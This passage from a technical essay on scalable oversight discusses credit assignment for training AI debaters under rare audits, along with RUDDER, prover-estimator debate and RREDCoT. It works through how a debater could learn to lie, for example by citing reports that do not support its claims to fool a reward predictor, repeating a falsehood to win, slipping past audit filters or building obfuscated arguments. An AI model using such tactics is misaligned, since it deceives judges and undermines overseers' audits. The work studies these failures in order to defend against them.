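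Unaudited transcripts are even more useful for the predictions in the middle of a debate. The prediction after turn 3 should equal the average of the final predictions for all the ways the debate could continue. Learning that average takes many examples of how debates continue, but no further verdicts. The trainer can therefore work in two stages:

1. Fit a model to the audited transcripts that predicts the chance of failure from a complete transcript.
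2. Use it to score all 100,000 transcripts, and train a second model to predict those scores from the first turn, the first two turns and so on.

The second model reproduces any mistakes in the first, so this approach cannot replace audits. But with this approach, the 50 failures are needed only to train the predictor to recognize a failed transcript.

### Choosing which debates to audit

Auditors could find more failures by concentrating on suspicious debates. Suppose a simple filter flags 10,000 of the 100,000 debates, and 32% of the flagged debates contain a falsehood, compared with 2% of the rest. If auditors split their 1,000 checks equally between the two groups, they would find about 170 failures, 160 among the flagged debates and 10 among the others. They would find about 50 if they chose all 1,000 debates at random.

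But 17% of these audits fail, while only 5% of all debates contain a falsehood. To correct this, the trainer weights each audited transcript by one divided by its chance of selection. Auditors check one in 20 flagged debates and one in 180 others, so the weights are 20 and 180. The audits find 160 failures among the flagged debates and 10 among the others, so the weighted total is 160 × 20 + 10 × 180 = 5,000, which is 5% of the 100,000 debates.

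If the filter uses only information that the predictor also has, a sufficiently flexible predictor could learn the right probabilities without weights. The weights are essential when auditors act on information the predictor lacks, such as a complaint from a user. To use weights, someone has to record every debate's chance of selection, and that chance must never be zero. If auditors ignored unflagged debates altogether, weighting could not account for the 1,800 falsehoods in them.

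The penalty should be based on the same numbers. A penalty of 100 for every failed audit would make the expected penalty 5 in a flagged debate and about 0.56 in an unflagged one, so a debater could gain by learning to avoid the filter. A penalty of 20 in flagged debates and 180 in unflagged ones keeps the expected penalty at 1 in both groups.

### Keeping or dropping the correction term

When audits are random, the predictor can be fitted to all transcripts, or fitted to audited transcripts and scaled by 0.01. In the bridge debate, either predictor gives rewards of −0.05 at turn 1, −0.60 at turn 3, −0.25 at turn 4 and −0.05 at turn 5, which add up to −0.95. RUDDER's correction term is then +0.95 if the debate is not audited and −99.05 if it fails an audit.

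The correction averages zero when the predictor is right, but its standard deviation is about 9.7, almost the same as the original penalty's. Redistribution has moved the average penalty to turn 3 but left the randomness of the audit at the end. A learner that credits each turn with all later rewards carries this noise back to every turn. Crediting each turn with only its own reward keeps the noise out of turns 1 and 3, but then the correction can't fix mistakes in those turns' rewards.

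Dropping the correction removes the noise. With an accurate predictor, the debater could learn from a handful of debates, instead of about 800, that the false claim is worse than the admission. But the debater would never receive the real penalty. Audits would only supply training data for the predictor, and the debater would learn to maximize the predicted return.

How safe this is depends on the predictor's accuracy. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that replacing the original rewards with the advantages of any fixed policy leaves the best policy unchanged. An optimal redistribution supplies such advantages. If they contain errors, the possible loss depends on how much more often another policy could reach a situation than that situation appears in the training data. The predictor therefore has to be accurate even in debates that the current debater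 would never produce.

### Correcting only the audited debates

A third option keeps the guarantee about the best policy with less noise. It adapts the doubly robust estimator, a statistical method that *The Partial Testimony of Logs* uses to correct a learned reward with randomized outcomes. The debater receives the predicted penalty in every debate. If auditors check the debate, the debater also receives the difference between the real penalty and the prediction for an audited debate, which is −95 here.

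| Treatment of the correction | Total with no audit | Total if the audit fails | Total if the audit passes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it in every debate | 0 | −100 | 0 | 9.7 |
| Drop it | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 | 0 |
| Pay it only in audited debates | −0.95 | −5.95 | +94.05 | 2.2 |

The standard deviations are calculated assuming that debates like this one truly have a 95% chance of failure. The reward for passing is large because it compensates honest debaters for all the unaudited debates in which the predictor wrongly penalized them by 0.95.

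The total is right on average for every transcript, however poor the predictor is. Suppose the predictor gives a particular falsehood only a 5% chance of failing an audit. The debater loses 0.05 in every debate and a further 95 in one debate out of a hundred, for an average loss of 1. Every policy therefore keeps its expected return, although the rewards no longer add up to the real return in each debate. This weaker form of return equivalence is enough to preserve the best policy.

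The trainer has to score each transcript before adding it to the predictor's training data, because a predictor that has already seen the verdict will appear more accurate than it is. The learner also has to credit each turn with all later rewards, or the correction never reaches turn 3. The noise falls only where the predictor is confident and right. For a debate with a 5% chance of failing, the standard deviation drops only slightly, from 2.24 to 2.18.

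Weighting by accuracy, as Arjona-Medina and colleagues did on Atari, would be misleading here. A predictor that always outputs zero is exactly right in all but 50 of the 100,000 debates, so it would receive almost full weight. A trainer using this method should measure accuracy on audited debates, separately for failures and passes.

### How a debater could exploit the predictor

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states that training on a learned reward assumes that raising the learned reward also raises the true one. Suppose the predictor gives claims about inspections a 65% chance of failing if they have no citation and 5% if they have one. If the trainer has dropped the correction, the debater can reduce the predicted penalty for its false claim from 0.65 to 0.05 by citing a report that doesn't support it, while the true expected penalty is still 1. With an 80% chance of winning,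 the false claim appears to be worth 0.75. The honest admission is worth at most 0.5, so training favours the false claim.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, where they trained a language model to propose improvements to the training of other models. Testing a single proposal could take about 45 GPU-hours, and they estimated that a typical training run would need 25,600 tests. They therefore used a second language model to predict how much each proposal would help, with 100 real experiments in its prompt as evidence.

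When those records stayed fixed, the predictor began to overestimate the proposals, and its rankings eventually became worse than random. Lin and colleagues largely prevented this by periodically testing proposals that the predictor rated highly and adding the results to its prompt. With these checks, the trained model's proposals reduced the loss on new tasks with standard language models by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, compared with 0.0065 for GPT-6-sol, a more capable model without this training.

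For debates, the equivalent is to audit some of the transcripts that training is about to reinforce most strongly, which are wins with a low predicted penalty. A filter for suspicious claims would select the opposite kind of debate. An audit programme probably needs both kinds, along with a random sample, and should weight each audited debate according to its chance of selection.

The predictor can also be too harsh. If it penalizes all statements about inspections, the debater stops making them, including the true ones that would have corrected the predictor. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that an algorithm that first fits a reward model and then uses it to guide exploration can get stuck and never collect the data it needs, however long it runs. Their own algorithm avoids this by fitting rewards and values together and favouring optimistic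 estimates.

A less demanding precaution is to penalize the debater for moving too far from a reference model, as is common in language-model training. This keeps debates closer to the ones auditors have already checked, but it also slows useful changes.

### How often to refit

Lin and colleagues updated the predictor only between stretches of training. Arjona-Medina and colleagues retrained theirs every 10,000 policy updates and whenever a new episode entered the buffer.

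Audits arrive too slowly for the trainer to copy either schedule directly. If each update of the debater uses 512 debates, auditors check about five of them and find one failure every four updates. Refitting the predictor after every 100 audits, or about 20 updates, would add about five failures to its training data each time. The trainer should refit sooner if the audits contradict the predictor. For example, if it predicts five failures in 100 random audits and auditors find 12, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

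Audits expose a new trick sooner when more debates use it. If every debate uses it, auditors have a 95% chance of checking at least one within 300 debates, which is less than one update. If 1% of debates use it, reaching the same chance takes about 30,000 debates, or almost 60 updates. The debater could learn a lot from the trick in that time.

Successful training also makes failures scarcer. If the share of debates with a falsehood drops from 5% to 1%, audits of the next 100,000 debates will find only about 10 failures. The trainer should therefore keep old audited transcripts. Their verdicts stay valid, because a false statement about a bridge is still false when the debater changes. But the patterns the predictor found in those transcripts may no longer hold, because a new debater may add citations to its false claims. Mid-debate predictions also go out of date, but the trainer can refit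 those on recent unaudited transcripts.

### Is a verdict on the whole debate enough?

Several theoretical results concern how much a learner can achieve with one label per episode. Two of them bound the learner's regret, the total return it loses over all episodes compared with the best policy.

Efroni and colleagues prove that with least-squares return decomposition, regret grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. They assume additive rewards and a finite number of states and actions. If the learner knows how the environment responds to its actions, the bound is roughly S × A × H × √K, for S states, A actions, H steps and K scored episodes. If a trainer grouped all debates into 50 situations and five types of turn, the bound would only become informative after (50 × 5)² = 62,500 audits, or more than six million debates, because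 regret can never exceed H × K. Learning may be much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee useful learning from 1,000 audits.

*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) studies binary labels, which are closer to an auditor's verdict. It assumes a logistic model instead of additive rewards, with episode features that the learner knows in advance. The regret bound again grows with the square root of the number of episodes, but it also grows with the square root of a constant, κ. This constant is at least 1/(p(1 − p)) for every possible episode, where p is the episode's chance of success. This minimum is 21 for a debate with a 5% chance of failing and about 1,000 for one with a 0.1% chance, so the guarantee is weak when some debates are almost certain to pass.

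Jia and colleagues reach a more encouraging conclusion. They compare outcome supervision, where the learner sees only the total reward, with process supervision, where it sees the reward for every step. They prove that outcome supervision needs no more data, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. Their method is again to fit step rewards by least squares. For any new policy, the error in its estimated return is at most on the order of

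H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of labelled episodes, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the new policy reaches a pair to how often the policy that produced the data reached it.

Coverage of individual steps is enough, which is surprising because errors at different steps could cancel out in the old episodes and add up in new ones. The proof relies on the assumption that the future depends only on the current state. If many episodes pass through a state, the steps before it can combine with many different continuations. A large error in those earlier steps would cancel in some of these combinations but not in others, so it would show up in the totals.

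Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that the data required grow with H⁴ for outcome labels and H³ for step labels. The extra factor of H is 3 if the steps are the debater's turns and 300 if they are 300 tokens, which is another reason to redistribute by turn. In an experiment on the MATH benchmark, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that training a verifier took 4.8 times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels. If the ratio were similar for debates, asking auditors to mark the false claim in each of the 50 failures would be well worth the small amount of extra work.

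All these comparisons depend on how the steps determine the outcome. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which learning from outcome labels requires exponentially more data than learning from step labels. Ren and Xie prove a similar result for tasks that succeed only if every step does. Even with good coverage, a learner may need about 2^H episodes for a task with H steps, which is over a million for 20 steps. An audit has this structure, since one false sentence is enough to fail it. But in Ren and Xie's worst case, nearly all episodes fail, and the labels give almost no information about individual steps. In the audit example, 95% of debates pass, and each pass means that no claim in the transcript was found false.

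### Do rare falsehoods meet the coverage condition?

Suppose the debater makes a certain kind of false claim in 5% of debates when the trainer collects the audits, and in 50% later. The ratio is 10, so the error bound grows by a manageable factor of about 3. But if the claim goes from one debate in 100,000 to one in ten, the ratio is 10,000. The bound then grows by a factor of 100, and the trainer would need 10,000 times as many audits to offset this. If the old debater never made the claim, the ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

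The 1,000 audits are also unlikely to include such a claim. They have a 63% chance of including a falsehood that occurs in one debate in 1,000, but only a 10% chance of including one that occurs in one debate in 10,000. The falsehoods that a debater discovers during training will often be rare ones, because training amplifies whatever the predictor has not learned to penalize.

The coverage condition is harder to meet with language. Jia and colleagues note that if each state contains all the text so far, covering the states means covering entire trajectories, and their result loses its advantage. A debate transcript is such a state. In practice, a predictor can treat a new false claim like similar ones it has seen, so it may be enough for the training data to cover the kinds of claim. The theorem does not establish this, and it would hold only if the predictor grouped claims by what makes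 them false.

The trainer can improve coverage by collecting more varied debates. In the Atari experiments, two of RUDDER's eight parallel players occasionally took unusual actions, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues used those stretches only to train the predictor. A debate trainer could similarly tell some debaters to try other tactics, and could audit their transcripts more often without training the debater on them.

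## When the penalty lands on the wrong turn

Prediction differences place a penalty at the turn where the failure becomes predictable, but the debater may have caused the failure earlier. In the favourable bridge debate, the predictor detected the false claim as soon as it appeared, so the penalty fell on the right turn. A predictor trained on 50 failures will often detect a false claim only after the opponent has refuted it, and sometimes won't detect it at all.

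### Two unfavourable bridge debates

Suppose the predictor can't read the inspection report. The false claim in turn 3 then looks much like any other statement about an inspection, and the predicted chance of failure rises only from 5% to 10%. In turn 4 the opponent quotes the page of the report that describes the corrosion, and the prediction jumps to 85%.

In another version of the debate, the opponent has not read the report either and only repeats that old steel can weaken. If the predictor has learned nothing about inspection claims, the prediction stays at 5% until the audit.

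| Turn | Prediction if the rebuttal reveals the falsehood | Reward | Prediction if nothing reveals it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (debater) | 5% | −5 | 5% | −5 |
| 2 (opponent) | 5% | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 3 (debater, false claim) | 10% | −5 | 5% | 0 |
| 4 (opponent) | 85% | −75 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 (debater) | 90% | −5 | 5% | 0 |
| 6 (opponent) | 90% | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| Correction term | | −10 | | −95 |

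As before, these figures leave out the reward for winning and assume that the trainer fits the predictor to audited debates.

When the rebuttal reveals the falsehood, most of the penalty (−75) goes to turn 4, which the debater did not write. As in the favourable case, a baseline can keep the −75 out of turn 5's reward but cannot move it to turn 3.

A learner that credits each turn with all later rewards still gives turn 3 a total of −95. The misplaced penalty harms learning when each turn gets only its own reward, which is also when redistribution removes the most noise.

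A well-calibrated predictor can still put the penalty on the wrong turn. Suppose auditors check 100 debates with a claim that looks like the one in turn 3, and 10 of those claims are false. A prediction of 10% is then exactly right. In 10 of the debates the opponent's reply raises the prediction to 85%, and in the other 90 the reply lowers it to about 2%, so the changes at turn 4 average zero across true and false claims together. At turn 3 all 100 debaters receive the same −5 whether or not their claim is true, even though a debater that has read the report knows which it is.

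### Counting the reply as part of the turn

A simple repair is to treat the opponent's reply as part of the outcome of the preceding turn. The reward for a debater's turn is then the change in predicted return from just before the turn to just after the reply:

r(t) = g(t + 1) − g(t − 1)

Turn 3 now receives −85 − (−5) = −80, and turns 1 and 5 receive −5 each. With the correction of −10, the rewards still add up to −100, so the best policy does not change.

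In the 100 similar debates, false claims now receive −67.5 on average and true claims +1.9, provided the predictions after the reply are also well calibrated. The gap between them is 69.4, compared with zero without the repair and 100 with a perfectly informed predictor. It is below 100 because some replies are misleading. A false claim that the opponent fails to refute receives about +3, and a true claim that the opponent attacks convincingly receives −80.

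The opponent should therefore not gain reward from the predicted penalty. If it did, it could learn to make true claims look false to the predictor. The trainer can avoid this by rewarding the opponent only for the judge's decision and the results of real audits.

Grouping fails when the rebuttal comes late. Suppose the opponent discusses another point in turn 4, the debater makes only the true remark about last year's lorries in turn 5, and the opponent quotes the report in turn 6. The predictions are 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 85%. Grouping puts −75 on turn 5, which contains nothing false, and leaves −5 on turn 3. Without grouping, the −75 would have stayed on turn 6, the opponent's closing turn, where it does no harm.

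Passing part of each reward further back helps only a little. If each turn also receives half of the next debater turn's reward, turn 3 gets −42.5, but turn 5 still gets −75. Whenever the share shrinks with distance, the most recent turn gets most of the blame.

The trainer needs to know which turn the rebuttal answers. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) uses a language model to find such connections. The model reads a finished episode and, for each important event, lists the earlier events that best explain it and gives each of them a weight. An algorithm then moves the reward from an event to its explanations in proportion to their weights, and repeats this for the explanations, keeping the total reward the same. In the bridge debate, the penalty could move from the failed audit to the rebuttal in turn 6, and from there to the claim in turn 3.

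Corcoll and colleagues tested this on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, with the whole reward given at the end. In one illustration, the first step moved the reward to three achievements, such as reaching stone. The second step moved part of it to earlier actions that had made those achievements possible, such as placing a table. Those actions would otherwise have received no reward. In episodes of up to 1,000 timesteps, agents trained this way scored about twice as high as agents trained with LaRe, an earlier method that uses a language model to help construct a learned reward. Plain PPO did little better than random play.

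The explaining model needs no failed audits to train on, which is an advantage here. But a language model probably learned in training how tools are made in such games, and it has no comparable knowledge of one particular bridge. GPT-4o also did poorly on Ge and colleagues' logs of failed agent teams, so it seems safer to ask the model only which earlier claim a rebuttal attacks. The opponent usually makes that clear, and the predictor can still determine the size of the penalty.

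### When nothing reveals the falsehood

If the prediction stays at 5%, these repairs have no change to move. The −95 is in the correction term, and its effect depends on how the trainer uses that term.

A learner that credits each turn with all later rewards gives −100 to turn 1 and −95 to turns 3 and 5. This is almost the uniform credit that redistribution was meant to replace, so redistribution has neither helped nor hurt. If each turn gets only its own reward, or if the trainer drops the correction, the debater gets no penalty for the false claim and training favours it.

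Only more information can fix this. The trainer can give the inspection report to the predictor or the opponent, or ask the auditors to name the false claim. The average correction after failed audits is a useful warning sign, since a value near −95 means the predictor is placing almost none of the penalty. A small correction is less informative, since it was only −10 in the debate where most of the penalty went to turn 4.

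### Repeating a falsehood is cheap

Once the predicted return already reflects a failed audit, further falsehoods barely change it. In the favourable case, turn 5 received −5 for repeating the claim, while the turn that first made the claim received −60.

This is correct as long as auditors never miss a false claim. If they noticed each statement of the claim independently 80% of the time, they would catch the claim in 80% of audits when it was made once and in 96% when it was made twice. An accurate predictor would then give −80 to the first statement and −16 to the second.

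The main difficulty is the debater's incentive, which remains even with perfect credit assignment. By turn 5 the expected penalty is already fixed at 1, so the debater can only increase its reward by winning. If repeating the false claim wins 80% of the time and admitting the error wins 50%, the debater learns to repeat the claim. A second, unrelated falsehood would add no penalty either. The habit may also spread to earlier turns, because training that makes a sentence more likely in turn 5 can make it more likely in turn 3.

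Since the penalty creates this incentive, the trainer has to change the penalty. One option is to penalize each false claim separately, which requires auditors to count them. Separate penalties would also suit additive models, in which two false claims incur twice the penalty of one.

Another option is to reduce the penalty for a debater that retracts. Suppose a retraction in turn 5 halves the expected penalty to 0.5:

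| Debater's choice | Chance of winning | Expected penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the corrosion in turn 3 | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Make the false claim, then retract it | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Make the false claim, then repeat it | 80% | 1 | −0.2 |

Retracting a false claim is now better than repeating it, and being honest from the start is still best. Waiving the whole penalty would go too far, because a false claim that was later retracted would then be worth as much as honesty.

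### A debater that nearly always lies on one side

In some debates the trainer assigns each debater a side. Suppose debaters assigned to argue that the bridge is safe make a false claim 95% of the time. The predictor can then use the question and the assigned side to predict a 95% chance of a false claim before the debater has written anything.

Most of the penalty therefore falls on the assignment. The false claim in turn 3 raises the prediction from 95% to 100% and receives −5. An honest admission at the same point lowers the prediction to 0% and receives +95. The two rewards still differ by 100, so the advantages are right. Weighted by probability, the rewards also average zero, since 0.95 × (−5) + 0.05 × 95 = 0.

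The trainer should subtract the prediction for the question and side alone. Otherwise turn 1 receives −95 whatever the debater writes.

The debater can learn from the +95 only if it sometimes tries the honest option. If honest admissions make up 5% of its answers, 44% of groups of 16 debates contain none, and at 1%, 85% of groups contain none. The predictor also needs audited examples of honest debates on that side to learn that the admission lowers the risk.

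The trainer can produce such debates by instructing some debaters to admit weaknesses. Arjona-Medina and colleagues' theorem on optimal redistributions also applies to episodes generated by a different policy, so an instructed debater's honest alternatives still rank correctly against the usual false claim.

Sometimes no honest argument supports the assigned side, and the rules forbid even a concession. The assignment then causes the failure, so the trainer should change the rules instead of looking for a better predictor.

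### Style and topic

Harmless features that accompany falsehoods also receive part of the penalty. Additive models cannot separate the effects of two statements that always occur together, and prediction differences assign the shared part of the penalty to whichever comes first. Suppose 5% of audited debates fail overall, but 30% fail when the debater opens by calling the answer obvious. That opening receives −30 instead of −5, and a later false claim receives a correspondingly smaller penalty.

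The effect of topic is easier to remove. If debates about bridges fail more often than others, the prediction for the question alone already includes the extra risk, so subtracting that prediction removes the topic's effect from the credit assigned to turn 1.

Whether a boastful opening deserves blame for a later false claim depends on why the two go together. A language model continues its own text, so a boastful opening may make it more likely to overstate the evidence later, in which case the opening deserves part of the blame. But if the debater's private reasoning before turn 1 already contained a plan to bluff, that plan caused both the opening and the false claim. Training the debater to open modestly would then not stop the false claim, and would remove a clue that the predictor uses.

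To tell these cases apart, the trainer has to know what would have happened with a different opening. Counterfactual methods try to find out.

### Replaying the debate with different turns

Li and colleagues' replay method, counterfactual Shapley credit, has four steps:

1. Choose a set of actions to replace.
2. Replay the episode from the start, drawing the replacements from a baseline policy. This can be the policy in training or a fixed reference policy.
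3. At every other step, reuse the original action if the state is the same as before. If the state has changed, draw a new action from the policy in training.
4. Record the effect of the set, which is the original return minus the replay's return.

An action's credit is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. This value is the average change in the effect when the action is added to the set, taken over every possible order of adding the actions.

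The replay reuses recorded outcomes wherever the state and action are unchanged, so luck that affected both versions cancels out. In a debate, the trainer would treat the original and every replay as audited, which removes the randomness of audit selection.

Replays also create combinations that the data lack, such as a false claim without the confident summary that always accompanies it.

The third step causes a problem in debates. If the state is the whole transcript, replacing the true opening in turn 1 changes every later state, so the debater writes a new turn 3 as well. If the debater makes the false claim half the time, replacing turn 1 prevents the failure half the time, as often as replacing turn 3 does. Working through the orders gives each turn −25, so in this debate the true opening gets as much blame as the false claim. The credit for the opening averages zero over many debates,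 but redistribution was supposed to avoid this kind of slow averaging.

A trainer could instead keep the original wording of later turns wherever it still makes sense. Replacing the opening would then leave the false claim in place, so turn 1 would get 0 and turn 3 would get −50. But if the trainer also keeps the repetition in turn 5 word for word, replacing turn 3 alone would no longer prevent the failure, and the method would split the blame equally between turns 3 and 5.

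The −50 also depends on the baseline policy. The baseline here is the debater's own policy, which would have made the false claim half the time anyway, so the claim receives half the penalty. For a debater that lies 95% of the time, it would receive −5, the same as with prediction differences. With a fixed, honest reference policy, it would receive −100. Li and colleagues show this dependence with a game in which an agent has to fetch a key and open a door. With random play as the baseline, all 13 steps of the best solution received similar credit until the door was open. The steps after the door received almost no credit when the baseline was an agent that can navigate but ignores walls.

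### What the experiments showed

In one of Li and colleagues' tests, which resembles a noisy audit, only the first of 100 actions affects the final reward, and the noise in every reward has a standard deviation ten times as large as that effect. Their method learned the task in every run, while REINFORCE and PPO learned it in about 58% and 5% of runs, respectively.

They also scored earlier methods on five criteria. By their assessment, RUDDER fully meets only one, that the credits add up to the return, and fails another, that actions with no effect get zero credit. They chose criteria that their own method satisfies, so the overall score is not very informative. They are right that RUDDER with an imperfect predictor gives credit to irrelevant actions. But in their own comparison of skill and luck, the ordinary advantage also gave zero credit to an irrelevant last action, and an optimal redistribution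 yields the same advantages.

The extra computation is harder to avoid. In a task with a long chain of correct actions, the method used 16 replays per episode. It needed fewer episodes than the methods it was compared with, but not less simulation in total. A debate with three debater turns has seven possible sets of turns to replace, so replaying each of the 50 failed debates once per set would add 350 audits to the original 1,000.

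The trainer could score the replays with the return predictor instead, but this would repeat the original error. A predictor that associates confident summaries with failure will predict a lower risk when the summary is removed, so the penalty will be assigned to the summary again. Real audits of a few well-chosen replays would be more useful than thousands of predicted ones.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

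All these methods assume that something in the transcript marks the false claim, or that someone could find it by checking. Barnes and Christiano found that this assumption can fail in debates between people, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is. A few flawed steps are enough to make the argument invalid, and the argument is so long that checking steps one by one is unlikely to find them. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

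This matters because the judge sees much the same thing when the argument is sound. A sound argument can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can claim that there must be a flaw somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the sound argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can prove with a quick test that factors exist. But reliably identifying which half of the claim is false would amount to factoring the number, which is far harder.

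They do not expect this example to cause trouble, because a judge could learn to distrust such arguments. Their physics debates worried them more because, as far as they could tell, someone could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. To do this, a debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that the claim implies the answer, and repeats. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has several false claims to build on without knowing which ones are false.

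A return predictor cannot locate such a flaw if doing so takes more computation than the predictor has. If it could reliably assign the penalty to the correct half of the RSA claim, anyone could use it to factor the number. Comparing many debates helps only if the same kinds of steps keep failing, and this recipe gives no reason to expect that.

Audits can still show how often arguments of this kind turn out to be wrong, which the debaters in these experiments didn't know. Suppose 30% of long arguments that depend on every step fail their audits, compared with 5% of all debates. The predicted risk would then rise as such an argument took shape, and the debater would learn to avoid it. But this would also discourage sound arguments of the same form. The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out were also long, with around 30 steps before they were half complete.

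However, the penalty may not need to reach the flawed step. The debater knew its answer was wrong and could have avoided the failure by giving a different one in turn 1, so it is correct to penalize the answer. A predictor that can run the quick test for prime factors would put the whole penalty on the claim that there are none, without having to identify which half of the argument was false. This works when the predictor can recognise a wrong answer as well as the debater can.

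### Prover-estimator debate

Another response is to change the rules so that nobody has to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the two sides different jobs. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. The estimator only states how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose estimate it considers wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in the next round. In the last round, a person judges a small claim directly.

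Suppose an argument has ten supporting claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither side can tell which. In an ordinary recursive debate, the opponent can attack only one claim, so it misses the flaw nine times out of ten. Here the estimator instead gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover then earns very little, because its reward depends on the size of the error.

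The rounds count down from d to 0, and the reward in round k is

ρ⁻ᵏ × direction × (result − previous estimate)

The direction is +1 if the prover said the estimate was too low, −1 if it said too high, and 0 if it accepted the estimate. The result is 1 if the claim follows from the answers to its supporting claims, and 0 if it doesn't. These answers are random draws from the estimator's probabilities, except in the last round, when a human decides the result. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Like RUDDER, this method rewards changes between successive predictions, but the prover has to predict the direction of each change.

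The number ρ measures how stable the argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If ten claims are all necessary, ρ is 10, because a 1% risk in each can add up to a 10% risk overall. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are.

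They prove two guarantees:

- An honest prover that has a stable argument, and can answer every claim in it, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator. With ρ = 2 and d = 3, this is 1/16.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to its share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error. A prover that is right half the time would earn at most about 1/32.

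The trainer can therefore tell from the prover's average reward whether training has worked. The second guarantee does not require stability, so an obfuscated argument cannot win. But a true argument that is unstable also loses, so the prover has to find a more robust one. In the bridge example, it would have to give several independent reasons to think the steel is sound instead of relying on one inspection.

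An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. The corrected definition above limits the overall probability of an error in each claim instead of conditional probabilities.

The estimator can be much larger than the prover. Its relative size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of supporting claims per round. That factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The guarantees hold on average over many questions, not for every debate. The results are theoretical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test how well language models learn under these rules.

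## Redistribution in language models: evidence from reasoning and dialogue

Most of the evidence for return decomposition comes from games and simulated robots, but researchers have also applied it to text. Zhang traces several language-model methods back to RUDDER. One of them, RED, fits a linear regression to the internal activations of an existing reward model to estimate how much each token contributed to the model's score. The experiments below involved long texts, single scores for whole conversations, and judges that debaters could fool, but none involved a rare penalty.

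### Reasoning with a known solution

A language model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers a maths problem, and GRPO gives all of them the same credit. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) apply RUDDER's optimal redistribution to this reasoning in *RREDCoT*. They use the model's own probabilities to predict the return instead of training a separate predictor.

At any point, the model can either answer or keep reasoning. Its expected reward therefore has two parts, one from answering now and one from reasoning further, and an optimal redistribution pays each segment of the reasoning for the change in both. RREDCoT estimates these changes in four steps:

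1. Split the reasoning at line breaks, then merge neighbouring pieces in which the model was least uncertain about the next token, until a chosen number of segments remains.
2. After each segment, measure the probability that the model would give the reference answer if it stopped there.
3. Measure the probability that it would continue with the reference solution, as a stand-in for the value of further reasoning.
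4. Add the changes in the two probabilities for each segment, scale the results, and multiply the updates for that segment's tokens by them.

These measurements take little compute because the model only reads the reference text and doesn't generate anything. On one set of reasoning traces they took about 0.3 GPU-hours, compared with about 80 for estimating the same values by sampling 20 continuations after each segment. Training with RREDCoT still needed 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as training without redistribution.

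Ielanskyi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, for 500 steps with each method:

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| Minerva | 90.6% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| MATH-500 | 78.1% | 80.4% | 82.3% |

RREDCoT did better on four of the five benchmarks and slightly worse on AIME 2025. The AIME competition has 30 questions, and the model answered each eight times, so the loss on AIME 2025 amounts to four answers out of 240 and the gain on AIME 2024 to 14. These differences are modest, and the methods were compared at the same number of steps, not the same amount of computation.

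The guarantee about the best policy is also weaker than it looks. Ielanskyi and colleagues note that return equivalence requires the weights to sum to 1. But in this experiment they scaled the weights so that their absolute values summed to 1, so the weights themselves sum to less than 1 whenever any are negative. Each token's update depends only on its own segment's weight, so a guarantee about totals gives little protection, as with RUDDER.

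GRPO gives a failed attempt a negative advantage, which RREDCoT multiplies by each segment's weight. As written, the formula would therefore give the largest penalty to the segment that most increased the probability of the right answer. A second experiment avoids this problem by measuring the probability of the model's own answer instead of the reference answer, so the segments that led to a wrong answer get most of the penalty. With a smaller model, this version beat a published GRPO-trained model on three of five benchmarks and did worse on two.

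### Attribution without the solution

Ielanskyi and colleagues distinguish credit assignment, which identifies the parts of a text that led to the reward, from attribution, which identifies the parts that led to the rest of the text. They compared RREDCoT with two attribution methods. One measures how much each segment affects the probability of the segments after it, and the other uses the network's gradients to measure how sensitive the output is to each segment.

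The two attribution methods agreed closely. RREDCoT agreed more with the compute-intensive sampled estimates, especially late in the reasoning. Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude that attribution without knowledge of the solution poorly indicates where reward should go, and that gradient descent already does much of the same weighting implicitly.

In the bridge debate, the true design load in turn 1 may influence the later turns as much as the false claim in turn 3 does. An attribution method would then give both a large share of the penalty. To tell them apart, the method needs information about why the debate failed.

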